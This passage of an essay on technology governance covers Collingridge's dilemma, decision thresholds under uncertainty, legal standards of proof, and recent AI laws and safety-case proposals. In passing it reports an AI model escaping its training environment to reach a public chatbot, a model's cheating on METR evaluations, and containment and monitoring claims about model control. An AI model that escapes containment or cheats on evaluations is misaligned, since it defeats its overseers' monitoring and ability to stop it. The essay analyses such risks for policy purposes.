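Electricity was also his example of what he called the "hedging circle". Planners worry more about a shortage than a surplus, so they make generous forecasts of demand and order enough power stations to meet them. The extra supply encourages people to use more electricity, perhaps by installing electric heaters, so the forecast seems to have been right and the planners order more stations.

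In the hedging circle, large power stations look like the safe choice because planners judge how serious a mistake would be by the shortage that would follow if demand grew as forecast. A plan to insulate houses looks risky by this standard, although people in insulated houses would need less electricity. The forecasters' good record is weak evidence of their skill, because the power stations they asked for helped make the forecasts come true.

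Collingridge thought that competition and dogmatic experts also made technologies harder to correct. Companies or countries that compete to build the best version of one technology may stop looking for alternatives. Experts often depend on the organisations that pay for their work. A few can also dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did in the 1930s, when his research led to a mistaken safe limit for lead. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a policy. He worried more about rules that kept important facts secret, because they shielded those facts from outside criticism.

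### Gaps in the advice

Genus and Stirling studied how Collingridge's ideas appear in research on "responsible innovation", which aims to steer new technologies towards what society needs. They found that writers in this field often cite the dilemma and sometimes mention corrigibility, but pay little attention to the hedging circle, the size of units, competition or dogmatism.

These writers also tend to overlook how much Collingridge owed to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought that governments should make small changes and that the groups affected should keep adjusting to one another. Collingridge went further, arguing that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. In 1992 he added that trial and error requires interest groups to share power, each with a veto. This is risky because a company that profits from a mistake could use its veto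 to stop anyone correcting it.

Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give weaker groups real influence. They also think urgent problems on the scale of climate change are difficult for a theory built on small steps. Small steps can add up to a large change, but Genus and Stirling accept that this only partly answers the objection.

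Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that without a forecast nobody can tell how much to pay for it. In the electricity example, the small stations cost £400 million more if the forecast is right and save £800 million if demand is half as high, so they are cheaper on average only if the chance of the lower demand is more than one in three. Collingridge wanted to do without such probabilities, and argued in *Critical Decision Making* (1982) that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without knowing what will happen to it. He was right that ten years is plainly a long time to build a power station, but the region can't tell from this whether avoiding the delay is worth £400 million.

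Croy points out that ignorance comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict the effects of petrol cars. He suggests that when people know very little, they should develop several kinds of a technology and make sure that some are easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt point out that Collingridge's stricter advice could prevent people from developing new technologies at all.

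### Cheap repairs and worst outcomes

Like supporters of the precautionary principle, Collingridge wanted people to act before the evidence was complete. Most versions of the principle start from how bad the harm could be, whereas Collingridge started from how cheaply people could correct a mistake. The two approaches can therefore lead to different decisions. For example, an unnecessary power station might waste £800 million without hurting anyone, so the precautionary principle would hardly apply, but Collingridge would object to building it.

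Suppose a skin cream might give some users a painful rash. Under the Wingspread Statement, the company would have to prove that the cream was safe. If any rash would appear within a day and clear up soon after people stopped using the cream, Collingridge would advise letting the company sell it and watching for complaints.

The decision to permit the sweetener is much less corrigible than the decision to permit the skin cream. A regulator could stop the sweetener's sale in a week, but the kidney damage would take about ten years to show, and she could not undo it. People sometimes call a decision reversible when they mean only that they can stop what they are doing.

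If nobody can repair the damage, people cannot learn by trial and error as Collingridge hoped. He then advises avoiding the decision, which is close to Taleb's rule against ruin. But corrigibility is a matter of degree, and he did not specify when a technology becomes too hard to correct.

Refusing a technology may also cause irreparable damage, as in Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. A government that faces this risk either way has to estimate how likely and how bad each mistake would be, although Collingridge distrusted such estimates. His advice is still useful for choosing how to refuse. A government that delays an AI model for six months can change its mind more easily than one that signs a treaty banning such models for fifty years.

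### The dilemma and forty years of regulation

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compared the dilemma with several decades of experience in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016). He found that the tension between knowledge and control was real, but that the United States and other industrial democracies had often managed it. He described three types of risk that governments had handled relatively well and three that they had found harder to handle.

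| Type of risk | Examples | How governments did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste | Well | People already understood how the harm happens |
| Complex system with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Well | A few competent organisations could add several layers of protection |
| Dangerous scientific research | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders | Well, or luckily | Funders and small groups of scientists could pause the work |
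| Newly discovered kind of harm | CFCs, acid rain, Los Angeles smog | Badly | The product was already in wide use, and the science was new |
| Harm that depends on how people react | Smartphones and driving | Badly | Behaviour is hard to predict and to police |
| Weakly defined technology | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | Badly | One name covers many different activities |

The first type conflicts most clearly with the dilemma. Chemists already know a great deal about the gases a new engine emits, even if the engine itself is unfamiliar. Parson found that people who wanted controls on such pollution often failed in their first one or two attempts, then succeeded as the pollution grew and engineers showed that they could reduce it. Control became easier with time, although millions of polluting cars were on the road before it came.

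He counts this as success only if the environment can withstand the delay. If a lake or a climate can collapse suddenly, regulators who catch up twenty years later may be too late to protect it. He is also cautious about the dangerous research, since the scientists may have assessed the risks well or may have gambled and been lucky.

Judging by the cases that went badly, trouble is more likely when the kind of harm is newly discovered than when the technology is new. With CFCs, governments faced new science, which sincere experts could doubt, and companies with good commercial reasons to encourage that doubt.

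Human behaviour also makes a technology's effects hard to predict. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. Engineers can measure a new engine's fuel consumption in a laboratory, but not how far people will drive.

Parson put AI among the weakly defined technologies because its capabilities are diffuse and keep changing, and its dangers depend on how people use it. A law about "AI" might cover a harmless spell checker and miss a dangerous program that its makers call something else. Legislators had similar trouble with cloning and stem cells, because scientists could easily get around clumsy bans as their methods advanced. Parson suggested giving expert regulators some authority to change what their rules cover, though he acknowledged that this would move power away from elected politicians.

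He chose and sorted the cases himself, and he says the types overlap and leave some risks out. The types help explain what went wrong, but they are not a tested method for predicting which technology will cause trouble next.

Frontier AI is also a narrower category than the AI he had in mind in 2016. It resembles nuclear power, which governments managed well, in that only a few companies can build the most capable models. But unlike a reactor, frontier AI has no single main use, and it lacks the near-universal agreement on strict controls that nuclear power had.

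### Collingridge's criteria and frontier AI

Frontier AI is capital-intensive, which Collingridge would have disliked. Developers train models in large data centres full of specialised chips, and the owners want to keep using them. A data centre is more flexible than a nuclear power station, though, because it can run a different model. A developer that abandons one faulty model loses the cost of training it but keeps the data centre. If governments banned the training of very large models, much more of the investment would be at risk, and its owners would resist much harder.

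The lead time for a new version of an AI model can be short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a power company can't replace a faulty reactor in seven weeks. But quick replacement only helps with faults that somebody has noticed, and a diffuse harm, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, could go unnoticed through many versions.

In Collingridge's terms, the units are very large. A few models serve hundreds of millions of people, so one fault can reach all of them at once. So can a correction, if the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's computers.

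Competition has mixed effects. A company that delays a model may lose customers to rivals, and a government that limits its own companies may worry about other countries. Most leading developers are also trying to improve the same general kind of model, which is the narrowing of alternatives that Collingridge feared. But a hospital that can switch to another company's model will find it easier to stop using a faulty one, unless both have the same fault.

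Users' dependence may become the most serious form of entrenchment. Croy saw an early version of this in educational software. He compared programs that make decisions in place of teachers with programs that inform teachers and let them decide. If a program only advises teachers, they can take over when it goes wrong, but a university that has replaced its teaching assistants with a marking program would have to hire and train people again. By the same reasoning, an office that keeps some staff able to do the work by hand is paying for corrigibility.

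Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a decision that cannot be corrected. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot make them delete their copies or install a corrected version. A government can order websites to remove the weights, but it cannot find every copy. If the model turns out to be dangerous, people have to defend themselves against its effects.

Some of Collingridge's criteria, however, favor publishing a model's weights. Users who have their own copy don't depend on one supplier, and they can study or change the model. But the developer can no longer withdraw it, and counting the options kept open doesn't settle which matter more. The users' freedom may matter more than the chance of a recall if the model is weak, but the ability to withdraw a model is much more important if it could help attackers cause enormous damage.

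A developer can withdraw a hosted model in a day and search its own records for the model's mistakes, so hosting makes a model easier to monitor and control. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo a break-in it has already carried out, and if someone steals the weights, the developer can't recall them. It also becomes harder to decide to withdraw a model as customers come to depend on it. If ten thousand companies had built a model into their payroll systems, the developer could still switch it off just as easily, but the companies' employees might not be paid.

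### The evidence dilemma

The governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a series of reports from Bengio and colleagues. The 2026 report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Xavier (2026) uses this dilemma as the starting point for his advice to public bodies in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*.

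This resembles Collingridge's dilemma but adds that a rule can become entrenched too. Suppose a government regulates models according to how much computing power developers use to train them. Companies hire lawyers who understand the rule, and officials build an inspectorate around it. Xavier notes that developers have recently made models much more capable by other means, including further training after the main run and using more computing power for each answer. The rule may miss dangerous models as a result, but the lawyers and inspectors will have reasons to keep it. Collingridge's criteria therefore apply to regulations as well as technologies.

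The two dilemmas also differ in why waiting is a problem. Collingridge was concerned that people who wait lose the power to change a technology. In the evidence dilemma, the problem is the harm that happens before people act, which can be serious even if the technology remains easy to control. For example, a chatbot might give unsafe medical advice for a year even though its developer could have withdrawn it at any time.

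The speed of AI progress makes the information problem worse than it was for the car. In Collingridge's example, people eventually learned what cars do because cars in 1980, like earlier ones, still burned petrol and filled the roads. After researchers have studied one AI model's effects for two years, most people may be using a different model. Some findings will carry over, since criminals want much the same things from each new model, but governments that wait for evidence may not get it.

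Xavier recommends that public bodies classify each use of AI partly by how easily they can reverse its errors. A clerk can correct a badly drafted letter before posting it, but a family that wrongly loses its benefits may also lose its home before an appeal succeeds. He also wants public bodies to review their rules every three or six months and agree in advance on warning signs that would automatically trigger stricter controls. He has not tested this plan, and whoever chooses the warning signs would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be to trigger the controls.

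## How much proof should be required

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a claim needs depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. An inspector needs better evidence to declare that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to declare that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

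Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims, because they could report how probable a claim is and let officials weigh the possible mistakes. Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that this division of labour is hard to maintain. One of her examples is a study of rats fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist must either risk a false alarm by counting a doubtful growth as a tumour or risk missing a real danger by ignoring it, and this choice affects any probability that scientists later report.

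She could list the doubtful slides separately, as METR did when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the model's cheating. Officials would then see how much the choice mattered. But a large study involves hundreds of such choices, and nobody can report the results for every combination.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a regulator must either take a protective measure or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed alarm. Both costs measure how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. If she acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If she does nothing, it is p × L. Acting is better when

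p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the threshold is

p* = C / (C + L)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed alarm does 99, the threshold for acting is a 1 percent probability that the threat is real. At a probability of 2 percent, the expected harm is 0.98 units from acting and 1.98 from doing nothing, so the regulator should act even though there is a 98 percent chance that the threat is not real.

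The sweetener regulator could ban the product or put a warning label on it. Suppose her ministry values preventing a case of kidney failure at £200,000. A ban would cost £100 million and, if the suspicion is right, prevent all 2,000 cases. A label would cost £5 million and persuade a quarter of users to stop. All these costs are invented.

| | Ban | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure, and of a false alarm (C) | £100 million | £5 million |
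| Harm prevented if the threat is real | £400 million | £100 million |
| Cost of a missed alarm (L), after subtracting the cost of the measure | £300 million | £95 million |
| Threshold | 25 percent | 5 percent |
| Expected gain if the probability is 30 percent | £20 million | £25 million |

Her advisers' estimate of 30 percent is above both thresholds, so either measure is better than doing nothing. The label is the better of the two, and the ban would be better only if the probability were above about 32 percent. The formula compares one measure with doing nothing, so a regulator who considered only the ban would adopt the ban and miss the better option.

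The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If half the users kept buying the sweetener from abroad, the ban would prevent only £200 million of harm, and its threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent.

This complicates a common argument for cheap rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes substantive regulation, such as a ban on an ingredient, from process regulation, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. It argues that weak scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation. Process rules usually cost less, which lowers the threshold, but they may also prevent very little harm, which raises it again. For example, a company's safety report doesn't protect anyone if nobody reads it. The better reason for process rules is that they produce evidence for later decisions, a benefit the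 formula leaves out because it covers only one decision.

The formula also fails if L is infinite. The threshold is then zero, and the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies any measure, which is the catastrophe principle that Manson criticised. Anyone who applies the formula to human extinction therefore has to assign extinction a finite value, and people disagree enormously about that value.

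### When nobody knows the probability

For AI, p may be even harder to settle than L is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no government should base its policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" considers three ways to justify an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can work out a driver's risk from the past crashes of similar drivers, but there are no past events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact, although nobody has observed one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small ones to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to rely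 on forecasters' own judgements, which differ widely.

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median answer was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of them gave 1 percent or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

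A good record of forecasting other events doesn't show whose estimate of an unlikely danger to believe. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95 percent chance of the better score. Their figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in much the same way, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts each would be enough. Nobody makes that many forecasts either, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds.

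Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. They admit that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the danger too, but set those reasons aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and it doesn't help determine which error is more common.

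A commenter on their essay replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they have no past extinctions or established theory to support that prediction either. Their objection is strong against a law based on someone's estimate of a 10 percent risk, but it does not show that doing nothing is safer.

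#### Using a range

A regulator only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, and sometimes every serious estimate is on the same side. The table applies three cost ratios to the medians from the 2022 forecasts.

| Cost of a missed alarm, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold | At the experts' 3 percent | At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 percent | Do nothing | Do nothing |
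| 99 | 1 percent | Act | Do nothing |
| 999 | 0.1 percent | Act | Act |

The disagreement matters only in the middle row. A cheap measure that would prevent much of the danger belongs in the bottom row, where both groups' medians support it. For measures in the middle row, the range does not settle the matter, so somebody has to decide whose estimates belong in it. Another commenter pointed out that a probability of extinction doesn't show how much a particular law would reduce it, and L depends on that reduction.

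Some people present the risk as a distribution rather than a single figure. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but thought single averages misleading and stressed that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent. However, the threshold formula for a decision that cannot wait uses the average. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The risk is very probably tiny, but its average is about 2.1 percent, so a regulator with a threshold of 1 percent should act. The spread matters more if she can wait, because it shows how much she might gain from finding out which figure is right.

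#### Asking experts in a structured way

Expert elicitation is a set of methods for collecting and combining specialists' judgements. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed one method in which experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Those who do well and are honest about how unsure they are then have more influence on the final estimate. Scientists used this method in the 1990s to advise on the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

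Volcanologists have seen many eruptions, so the questions used to test their judgment resemble the ones they are needed to answer. Test questions about AI benchmarks do not resemble a question about human extinction in this way. Expert elicitation is more convincing for narrower events, such as whether a model will pass a certain hacking test within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind.

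Experts can also divide a disaster into steps and multiply the chances of each. Suppose they put the chance that a model can break into a power grid's controls at 50 percent, the chance that somebody then uses it to try at 10 percent, and the chance that the grid's defences fail at 10 percent. The result is 0.5 percent. Testers can check the first figure, and engineers can partly check the third, but the second is still a guess. The result also omits every route to a disaster that the experts did not think of.

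#### Ranking outcomes

Some decision rules, such as maximin, use a ranking of outcomes from best to worst instead of probabilities. But applying maximin also means deciding which outcomes are realistic enough to include, and that requires a rough judgement of probability.

A safer approach is to choose measures that leave people better off whether or not the threat is real. A company that protects its model's weights from theft benefits even if the model is harmless, because the weights are valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The first commenter also wanted the policies to help if the risk is high.

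Few strong measures meet this condition. If a model is harmless, delaying it for six months only makes its users wait. A ranking cannot show whether the delay is worthwhile, because that depends on how much worse the bad outcome is and how likely it is.

### Legal standards for uncertain hazards

Courts also decide under uncertainty, using several standards of proof. The threshold formula can be used in reverse to show how bad each standard treats a false alarm as being, relative to a miss. For example, a court that acts only when it is at least 75 percent sure treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss.

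| Standard, from weak to strong | An example of its use | Rough probability | Costs of error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | American police briefly stopping someone | 25 percent | A missed alarm is 3 times as bad |
| Balance of probabilities | Most civil claims | Just over 50 percent | Both are about equally bad |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital in the United States | 75 percent | A false alarm is 3 times as bad |
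| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 90 percent or more | A false alarm is at least 9 times as bad |

Courts seldom attach figures to these standards, so the percentages are only illustrative. The eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91 percent.

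If a missed alarm is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold for acting is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which is far below even reasonable suspicion. A regulator who had to show, by any of the four standards, that a catastrophe was likely would act much too late. Legislators can avoid this by requiring proof of a risk instead of proof of harm. A judge applying the ordinary civil standard may then find it more likely than not that a model has a 2 percent chance of killing thousands of people, without finding that anybody will probably die.

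European law on precaution roughly follows the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the Precautionary Principle* (2000), which allows officials to act if a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" and too much uncertainty remains for a full assessment. Their measures must be proportionate and open to review as the science improves. The Commission did not shift the burden of proof to companies in general. Makers of drugs and pesticides already had to show that their products were safe before selling them, and officials could decide case by case whether to require the same for other products.

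*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned how much evidence is enough to justify a precautionary ban. Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic that only Pfizer produced, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council, which represents the governments of the EU's member states, banned this use in 1998. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the use posed no immediate risk to public health.

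The court upheld the ban. It held that officials may not act on "mere conjecture", but need not wait for conclusive evidence. The data available when they act must adequately support the belief that the risk exists. The court also allowed the Council to depart from its committee's advice if the Council gave scientific reasons of similar weight. By this test, the two rat studies would probably justify action against the sweetener, but a general feeling that new chemicals are dangerous would not.

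World trade law has a similar rule for food safety and for animal and plant health. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement lets a country restrict a product provisionally "on the basis of available pertinent information" when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Outside Article 5.7, the country needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports the restriction.

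The best-known case about these rules, *EC–Hormones* (1998), concerned Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe did not rely on Article 5.7, because it meant the ban to be permanent. It argued that the precautionary principle applied anyway, as a general principle of international law. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Article 5.7 reflected the principle, but that Europe still had to base its ban on a risk assessment. Europe's studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle.

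One scientist, George Lucier, gave the judges an estimate that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating beef treated with oestrogens. No study of patients could detect one extra case among 110,000. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely on respected scientists who are in the minority, but found Lucier's estimate insufficient because he had not based it on his own studies of hormone residues in meat. Evidence of a diffuse threat can fall short of even a moderate standard of proof because so few people have studied the threat.

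Europe later made its ban on five of the hormones provisional and did rely on Article 5.7. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected the view that a country needs a "critical mass" of new evidence before it can call the existing science insufficient. It did not decide whether the new ban was lawful.

### The AI statutes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). The incident must involve something like help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

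SB 53 does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". This matters less than it might, because California does not have to prove that any model poses such a risk before the law applies. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. This fits Bommasani and colleagues' advice that California adopt policies that would generate better evidence. But a developer could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model without breaking these rules.

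SB 53 does use familiar standards of proof in its protections for employees who report dangers. An employee is protected if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If she shows on the balance of probabilities that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her in the same way without the report.

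The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm that can spread widely and affects public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This includes diffuse harms that California's definition leaves out. For example, a model that made millions of people slightly lonelier might pose a systemic risk, even though it would not cause 50 serious injuries in one incident.

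The Act puts more of the burden on developers than SB 53 does. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to belong to this class. The developer must then test it, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. It can avoid these duties by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission has to justify stronger intervention. It can request protective measures if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to withdraw the model where necessary.

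A company can prepare the same evidence for both laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats catastrophic and systemic risks together, mainly for models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use in only some cases, where a model might get round human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The state would have had to persuade a court that a risk was unreasonable, but it could have done so before any harm occurred. Later amendments removed this prohibition and brought the Act close to California's SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

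Anthropic's draft federal bill would restore a power to stop a model but put the burden of proof on the government. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts noted that none of the AI incidents recently disclosed by leading developers had caused harm on that scale. The department would have to prove only a risk of such harm, however, not that it had already happened.

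The next table places these rules on the scale of legal standards. The placements are approximate because courts have hardly begun to interpret the AI laws.

| Closest standard | Rule | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of danger needed | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Large developers must show how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks |
| No proof of danger needed | EU AI Act, duties of developers | Developers above the computing threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, or substantiate a claim that there are none |
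| Reasonable suspicion | European Commission's communication of 2000 | Officials must show reasonable grounds for concern |
| Reasonable suspicion | SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | The country must show that the evidence is insufficient and that the available information supports its measure |
| Between suspicion and balance of probabilities | *Pfizer* | EU institutions must show that scientific data adequately support the risk |
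| Between suspicion and balance of probabilities | EU AI Act, measures the Commission requests | The Commission must show a serious and substantiated concern |
| Probably the balance of probabilities | RAISE Act as first passed; Anthropic's draft bill | The government must persuade a judge that the risk exists |
| Clear and convincing evidence | SB 53, retaliation against employees | The developer must show that it had an independent reason |
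| Beyond reasonable doubt | None of these rules | |

### Putting the burden on developers

None of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to prove that its model is safe before training it. Several proposals would change this. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

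This statement's burden of proof is close to the Wingspread Statement's, but the standard is much higher. A company would have to convince most of the relevant scientists and get the public's agreement, so proving its case to a regulator would not be enough. This statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would count them.

OpenAI made a more modest proposal on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI wanted these documents to become full safety cases eventually, and called that an "aspirational north star".

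A safety case should be defensible as well as structured, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not damage any computer outside the company. It could rest on three smaller claims:

- the model cannot leave its isolated test environment, because skilled attackers tried to break out and failed;
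- if it does leave, the company's monitoring will notice within minutes, because it noticed in earlier trials;
- staff can then stop the run before the model does damage, because they have practised doing so.

A reader can challenge each of these claims separately. When a model that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot in September, the monitoring worked but the company was slow to stop the run. A safety case that relied on the third claim, that the company would stop the run promptly, would have been wrong.

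OpenAI's guidelines address that failure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend a system that alerts a staff member and automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. They also recommend using partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of the test environment, and storing records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would greatly improve on current practice.

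### Whether a developer could meet the standard

Whether a developer can write a good safety case depends on the claim the case has to support. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable before a developer can pass or fail.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), distinguishes four arguments that a developer might use to show its model is safe. It can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that other AI systems which have earned people's trust judge it safe. The first is the easiest to support with tests, but developers lose it as models improve. OpenAI has already placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber capability, so for cyberattacks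 it has to rely on its controls or on the model's behaviour.

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake. Suppose one safety case in 100 has a serious flaw, and a model with a flawed safety case has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. By the reasoning of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, the risk is then at least one in 1,000, however low the developer's estimate in the safety case. The developer could meet a standard of 1 percent, but would need several independent arguments to meet a standard of one in a million.

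Safety cases can also be bad without anybody noticing, as has happened in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated their work as paperwork. A developer that has already spent heavily on a model has at least as strong a reason to assume that the model is safe.

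OpenAI concedes that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its proposal is achievable largely because it does not yet define the standard developers must meet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, went further and proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. "Sufficient" remains undefined, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement. If a company makes that judgement about its own model, its burden of proof is nominal, because it does not have to convince anyone else.

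The Future of Life Institute's standard has the opposite weakness, because scientists disagree so widely about the danger of superintelligence that they are unlikely to agree soon that anyone can build it safely. Such a standard can be met in principle, since nearly all physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe before it started running. But they had a well-tested theory and evidence from billions of years of natural collisions, and AI researchers have nothing comparable.

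A safety standard that nobody can meet has the same immediate effect as a ban. In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. The condition may have seemed achievable, but the federal government had still not met it by 2025, and no company had begun a new station in the state.

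Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional one gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, because success would let them proceed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If such a law really were permanent, no discovery about safety would change the outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects both a ban and a pause. On 30 November he proposed requiring developers to assess risks before training and letting the government block models it considers unsafe after independent tests.

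Legislators should therefore justify a standard that nobody can currently meet as they would a ban, by counting what people lose while it lasts. If superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and its development could wait twenty years, a standard that stops it may be well worth the delay. Applying the same standard to every new model would also stop software that translates letters or reads X-rays. Stopping such software would rarely satisfy the threshold formula, because C would be much larger and L much smaller.

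## The demand for controlled replication before action

A safety standard that no company can meet works as a ban. If the government has to meet an impossible standard instead, the company can go ahead however worrying the evidence is. Some opponents of regulation have asked for something close to this by insisting on repeated controlled studies before anyone acts. In its strictest form, their argument has three premises:

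1. A government should regulate a technology only if scientists have established that it causes harm.
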